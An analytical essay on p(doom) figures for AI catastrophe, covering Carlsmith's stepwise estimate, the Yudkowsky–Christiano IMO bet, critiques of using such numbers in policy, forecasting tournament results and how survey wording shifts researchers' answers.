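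Carlsmith tried to meet Yudkowsky's objection by rewriting the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his answers consistent. He also pointed out that a shorter argument can hide conditions that all have to hold, and that a bias in one method does not make another method better. Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, so the objection must be to the inputs.

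Yudkowsky criticized the wrong input. He complained that Carlsmith gave only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. A commenter answered that the 80% was for strong incentives to build a much more narrowly defined kind of system, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. The commenter still thought Carlsmith had committed the fallacy. Raising that input to 100% lifts the result only from 5.1% to 6.4%, while raising both of the 40% inputs to 100% lifts it to 32%. Yudkowsky's point about imagined surprises also applies best to those two inputs. If safe AI turned out to be very hard to build, and unsafe AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, people would have reason to expect trouble containing it.

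In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. The change confirms that the original estimate was unstable, as he had warned, but it doesn't show that splitting the question into steps caused the error. He had given numbers because he thought they would make disagreement more productive than a phrase like "significant risk" would. The numbers did let his critics name the step they rejected.

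*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* applies the same reasoning to events that can happen in several alternative ways, where the opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Someone who lists ten mutually exclusive routes to disaster and gives each a modest-sounding 5% arrives at a total of 50%. Arguments for doom that list many routes therefore need as much scrutiny as arguments for safety that list many steps.

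### The Olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky did give a number in November 2021, while debating the pace of AI progress with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. They disagreed about how likely an AI was to perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more and said he would have to think longer before going higher. Christiano put it at 8%, and gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at an IMO by then.

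Christiano (2022) set out the terms of the bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The AI had to exist before the contest and work under its time limits. An existing prize challenge also required developers to release the AI as open source beforehand. Yudkowsky thought the open-source requirement was a foolish obstacle and forecast only that the technical ability would exist by the end of 2025.

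In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level IMO results. The IMO certified only Google's, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). A public prediction market on the question resolved yes, and Christiano agreed with the resolution.

Christiano had decided in advance that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit". A bit is a factor of two, and Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because their probabilities for that outcome, 92% and 84%, were nearly the same.

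Yudkowsky won the comparison, but his forecast was poor. Both men thought a gold medal unlikely, and their Brier scores are about 0.71 for Yudkowsky and 0.85 for Christiano. A forecast of 50% would have scored better, at 0.25. Soon after the terms appeared, one trader reported pushing the prediction market's price down from 58% to 40%, still far above both forecasts.

Christiano also explained beforehand that the result would be weak evidence about their deeper dispute, because he was testing an intuition about a field he had never worked in, with almost no trend to extrapolate, and neither man had thought about it for long. The result also depended on luck in which problems were set. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that both companies' systems solved the same five of the six problems. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth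 was much harder than anything it had solved, so Christiano's doubts about the hardest problem held up better than his doubts about gold.

He still thought the event should change some of his beliefs. He had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, though he would raise it less if the AI failed on the hardest problems. Both men had made up their numbers, but by writing them down they fixed in advance how much each would gain or lose.

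### What he says about p(doom)

Yudkowsky usually describes the danger from AI in words rather than numbers. In an April 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he announced a strategy of "death with dignity". He wrote that it was "obvious at this point" that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI pursue the goals people intend (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). In a 2023 session with the podcast Bankless, he told listeners who had given up hope to pursue their mediocre ideas "until the world ends" (*Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*).

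In September 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He told the reporter Reed Albergotti that "someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening" (Albergotti 2025, *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*). The book's title makes a conditional claim about what happens if someone builds superhuman AI. A p(doom) figure also depends on whether anyone will build it, so a person could fully accept the title and still have a low p(doom) if they expected governments to stop the technology.

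Most of the percentages attributed to Yudkowsky come from other people. In *Why I am not as much of a doomer* (2023), Scott Alexander wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to think >90%", but this is Alexander's interpretation. In *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times reporter recalls Yudkowsky saying at their first meeting that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill the reporter. This is a direct report of something he said, but it relies on the reporter's memory, and Yudkowsky may have been exaggerating in conversation. The two figures are also far apart, since a 90% chance of death leaves a 10% chance of survival, twenty times the 0.5% left at 99.5%.

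Yudkowsky opposes the use of p(doom). The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* was written partly to correct its author's own vague assumption that he had started the custom. Its discussion also covers a narrower question, the chance of doom if people build superintelligence soon with present techniques. One commenter objects that developers will be using different techniques by then, so the answer could greatly overstate the real risk. If Yudkowsky offered 99.5% as a considered estimate, he went against his own advice, since he has published no calculation that produces that figure.

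### Judging his record

Critics object that Yudkowsky gets the influence of a confident forecaster without risking a bad score. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) accused him of claiming a great record while having hardly any scored forecasts. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that Yudkowsky would probably call himself a better thinker in general than most users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, but did not claim a better forecasting record than theirs. Jotto999 partly agreed and changed "claimed" to "implied".

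They were arguing partly about Gato, a 2022 DeepMind system that could both play games and handle language. When it came out, Metaculus users moved their AGI forecasts much earlier, and Yudkowsky mocked them for it. Kokotajlo agreed with him because Gato combined already published methods. One of the forecasters replied that the Metaculus question required a single system with both abilities, and that he had doubted anyone would bother to build one soon. Yudkowsky may have seen the development coming, but it is much easier to mock a revision afterwards than to publish a date beforehand.

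Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, reviewed Yudkowsky's older predictions. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably by 2008 or 2010. Debating Robin Hanson in 2008, he imagined a few programmers in a basement setting off an intelligence explosion with little computing power. The leading projects now use enormous amounts of it. Garfinkel also reports Yudkowsky's recollection that his credence in doom was "around the 50% range" in the early 2010s, which Garfinkel considers much higher than the arguments of the time justified.

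Garfinkel admits that he deliberately chose bad predictions and that a full survey would show a better record. He later wrote that he would either drop the post's overall claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly. He was also too harsh in suggesting that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken account of these failures. In the 2021 timelines essay, Yudkowsky quotes his own 1999 forecast of nanotechnological war before 2015 and admits that he too had once found poor reasons for predicting AGI.

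Commenting under Jotto999's post, Christiano thought that in the 2008 debate Yudkowsky had been far more accurate than Hanson about how soon AI would matter, but that the growth of billion-dollar projects counted against the basement scenario. Another participant replied that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released the language model GPT-2. Zack M. Davis pointed out that Hanson had made at least one clear error, in expecting AI to use a hand-built database of facts well before it could use ordinary human writing. But Davis warned that judging afterwards whose worldview made events less surprising is too subjective to count as a track record.

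The timelines essay is also hard to score. In the later LessWrong thread, a critic called it bad manners for Yudkowsky to deride Cotra's clear forecast without publishing his own. A defender quoted his admission that his median was well before 2050. That rules out a median of 2050 or later, but it would fit 2025 or 2040 equally well. In the essay, he also suspected that simply scaling up the existing GPT design would stall not far beyond GPT-3, perhaps at the level of a future GPT-4. AI models have gone far beyond that, but developers have also changed how they train them, and he gave no probability, so nobody can score this prediction cleanly either.

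In the essay, Yudkowsky told Open Philanthropy that people with a model good enough to date AGI should also be able to make bold predictions about the nearer future. Critics can fairly ask the same of someone who is nearly certain of doom. He would probably answer that an outcome is sometimes predictable when the path to it is not, just as he thought AGI was certain to come eventually but very hard to date. This position is coherent, but it gives outsiders few ways to test him before the outcome arrives. Christiano wrote that the two had also looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, to give him a chance to make some very surprising predictions, but had found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days".

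## The dispute over p(doom) figures, 2023 to 2026

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade". Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that Anthropic's warning had prompted more questions about p(doom). By October, Harford (2026) was calling the term "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)*.

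Officials and AI researchers had been giving such numbers for years, and they interpreted them very differently. Hubinger meant his 10% as a warning. Lina Khan, while chairing the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, according to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024).

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, repeats Yudkowsky's first complaint about the collider figures, that a number lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. She also misreports Hubinger's forecast. She correctly quotes it as "within the next decade" but restates it a few lines later as "by 2030", which shortens it from ten years to about four.

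### Different questions under one name

Scott Alexander gave his own estimates in *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, after someone misreported them. He defines a point of no return, after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass that point will want to eliminate humanity. If they do not eliminate humanity, he gives "an additional 30% chance" that something else permanently curtails human potential, such as partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values or a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence.

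Alexander's p(doom) is 20% if only the first outcome counts as doom and 44% if both do, because the 30% applies to the remaining 80% (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44). Neither figure has a deadline. In the scenario Alexander thinks most likely, the point of no return comes in the late 2030s or early 2040s, so his answer to Hubinger's question about the next decade would be lower than 20%.

His figures also depend on what people do. The 20% assumes that companies keep up their present safety efforts, and he would raise it to 50% if they did only what normal commercial incentives encourage. A p(doom) is therefore partly a forecast of how hard people will try to prevent doom, which makes it awkward to use in deciding how hard to try. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay used asteroids to illustrate the problem. If everyone were sure that engineers would deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance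 of an impact would be close to zero, but engineers would still need to deflect them. Forecasters avoid this problem by estimating the risk if nobody intervened. The commenter saw no such baseline for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable so they can sell them.

Definitions of doom vary too. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count as doom extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of humans' ability to make meaningful choices. They exclude a future in which AI holds political power but lets people run their own lives. Their time frame is a few thousand years. They note that "the stricter the notion of doom, the lower its probability".

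### The case against using the figures in policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept p(doom) estimates as an academic exercise and as a possible aid to private decisions, but object when governments rely on them. A government that restricts the open release of AI models, for example, burdens people who may reasonably doubt the danger, so it owes them an explanation of the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster could justify an estimate by induction from past cases, deduction from a theory or personal judgment, but that all three fail for AI extinction.

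Estimating a probability by induction requires a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases. Car insurers have records of similar drivers, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that switching from one set of records to another might change a risk estimate by 20%. For AI, the reference classes people have proposed include the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. None of these provides much evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

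Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by deduction. They extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. No comparable theory exists for AI, but Cappelen and colleagues offer a structure, with four ways for humanity to survive: scientists hit a barrier, governments ban the research, the AIs' goals turn out to be compatible with human survival, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Doom requires all four to fail, so its probability is a product of conditional probabilities, as in Carlsmith's calculation, and the inputs are again guesses. Cappelen and colleagues argue that only an unreasonably confident optimist could rule out a significant risk. But a person who gives each safeguard a 68% chance of working,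 which does not sound wildly confident, arrives at a risk of about 1% (0.32⁴ ≈ 0.01).

The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might still ask people to trust it because of a good record on other questions. They answer with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability, and G does the same but never goes below 1%. F is the better forecaster, but needs on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Under the Brier score, F needs about a trillion.

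This is because G's mistakes are rare and small. G's minimum, ε, is 0.01. Only a fraction ε of the events have a true probability below ε, and G's expected loss on those events under the logarithmic score is also of order ε, so the average loss per forecast is of order ε², or 1 in 10,000. Single scores vary much more than that by luck, with a variance of about 0.1. The standard deviation of the average over N forecasts is √(0.1/N), which falls below ε² only when N is of order 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, the average loss is of order ε³, so N is of order 1/ε⁶.

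Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating small risks, because the enormous number of forecasts they say is needed comes largely from their set-up. If F and G answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough. If every question also had a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough, since around five of the events would happen and G's forecasts would imply at least ten. A tournament of rare events could therefore detect someone like G. It still couldn't show that skill at predicting coups or dam failures carries over to AI, so the missing reference class is the stronger part of their argument.

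They also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment in parts of the AI safety community. They mention that people may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but set those reasons aside because, in their view, the burden of proof is on people who want restrictions.

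They worry most about people multiplying these figures by billions of lives, since even a 1% risk then seems to justify almost any measure. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) gives a small example in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, where he explains why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematicians working on AI safety. If mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. The population is known, but the 0.1% is a supposition, and at 0.0001% the same calculation gives about 8,000. How much a group of mathematicians would change the risk is, if anything, harder to estimate than the risk itself.

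Narayanan and Kapoor criticize the figures much as Yudkowsky does. They want to "cut the charade of quantification", and they praise the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, for stating its fears bluntly in words, although they strongly disagree with the statement. Yet Yudkowsky is nearly certain that superhuman AI would kill everyone, while Narayanan and Kapoor advised governments in 2024 to reject restrictions on AI development and thought such restrictions were likely to increase the risk. They also disagree with him about intuition. Yudkowsky distrusts the numbers because he thinks they may be worse than his unspoken judgment, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the judgment as well and write that forecasters' hunches about AI extinction are no more credible than anyone else's.

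### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

One commenter under the essay asked whether the uncertainty also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's own position, since if nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident that restrictions would raise it. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter thought those policies should also have to help if the risk is high. This is the most damaging reply, because an unreliable estimate of 10% is no evidence that the risk is low. Putting the burden of proof on those who want restrictions is a political choice, and a reader who fears extinction more than overregulation could put it on those who oppose them.

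Alexander's 2024 defence of probabilities for one-off events weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less, because they say they largely agree with him. They don't object in principle to giving extinction from AI a probability, and complain only that the existing estimates are unreliable and lack justification.

Defenders of forecasting add that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, since calling a risk "negligible" is also a claim about probability, but a vaguer one than "1 in 10,000". They also point to unusual events that forecasters predicted well. On Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, when some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. But wars have many precedents, and forecasters could use public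 satellite photographs of troops to revise their estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor object that there is little evidence of that kind for AI extinction.

Katja Grace, who runs one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, defends the researchers' guesses in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). She writes that policy always rests on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone states them. She adds that even inaccurate guesses are useful for showing that many researchers worry about extinction, since people used to say that nobody who works in AI does. She does not consider the forecasts very reliable, and would rather people took them as a reason to look more closely at the problem than acted on the exact figures.

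### The tournament and its first results

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists in various risks exchanged arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less.

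The organisers paid participants for persuading others, but "few minds were changed", according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if the participants were patiently weighing evidence about the distant future. It makes more sense if people look for support for what they already believe when any embarrassment from being proved wrong is far off. In a smaller follow-up, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, and neither group moved much.

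Some of the gap may reflect who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered pathogens and nuclear war, which suggests that the estimates depend on general outlook as well as knowledge of AI.

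Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who did rely on these figures should prefer the superforecasters'. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute has since checked 38 of the tournament's short-range questions. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
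| Score on MATH, a set of competition maths problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios. But they are far from independent, because all four resulted from the same unexpectedly fast progress in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four.

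The results are a reason to distrust the superforecasters' 0.38%, to the extent that they reached it by expecting slow progress. The results do not show that the experts' 3% was right, because powerful AI could arrive early and still be harmless, and none of the four questions tests whether it would be. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. Short-range accuracy is therefore little help in choosing between the extinction figures.

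Superforecasters have since changed their minds about AI's importance, though the tournament's arguments had not moved them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers the same people gave in mid-2025 and about nine months later. On a ten-point scale of AI's impact by 2040, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which closed about half of the gap. Both groups can evidently respond to visible progress, but they have had no comparable evidence on whether advanced AI would kill everyone.

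The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert surveyed in May and June 2026 gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. These figures aren't comparable with the 3% from 2022, because a catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Asking about slow and rapid progress separately is still an improvement, because it separates disagreement about how fast AI will progress from disagreement about how dangerous it is.

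### How wording changes the answers

Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and randomly assigned them different versions of the extinction question. The broadest version asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. Another version counted only outcomes caused by human inability to control AI, and a third counted only those within 100 years. Neither of these narrower events can be more likely than the broad one, but one of them had a median of 10%. As a group, the respondents committed the conjunction fallacy, an error that Yudkowsky conceded numbers can expose.

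The answer format can matter far more. In a survey of the public connected with the 2022 tournament, people who answered in percentages gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100. Others saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), their median was about 750,000 times lower, or about 1 in 15 million.

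This result casts doubt on the median of 5%. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen such a large effect only once, and that a person who meant 0.0001% would write 0% or 1% rather than 5%. Researchers who have thought a lot about the social impact of superhuman AI also give figures similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who have not. These points are fair, but the last one shows only that the answers are stable among people who all answer in percentages. The low figures are not clearly more accurate, since the lightning example may have pulled some people's answers down as much as the percentage scale pulled others' up.

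Sometimes the misreading happens when the results are reported. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had instead estimated what share of the survey's panel would later say that the rapid scenario fitted best. The discussion under *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected its wording after readers complained.

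The choice of respondents can affect the average more than anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk gave an average of 50.5% on a version of Grace's broad question, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already, and the organisers had also changed the question's wording and offered ranges to choose from.

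Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the broad question to 241 AI models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. Estimates from newer models were closer together than those from older ones, but not higher. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that published medians could act as anchors and narrow later forecasts without new evidence, and something similar may be happening here. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks they are probably repeating what people have written. A chatbot's p(doom) may be an average of human guesses with most of the disagreement removed.
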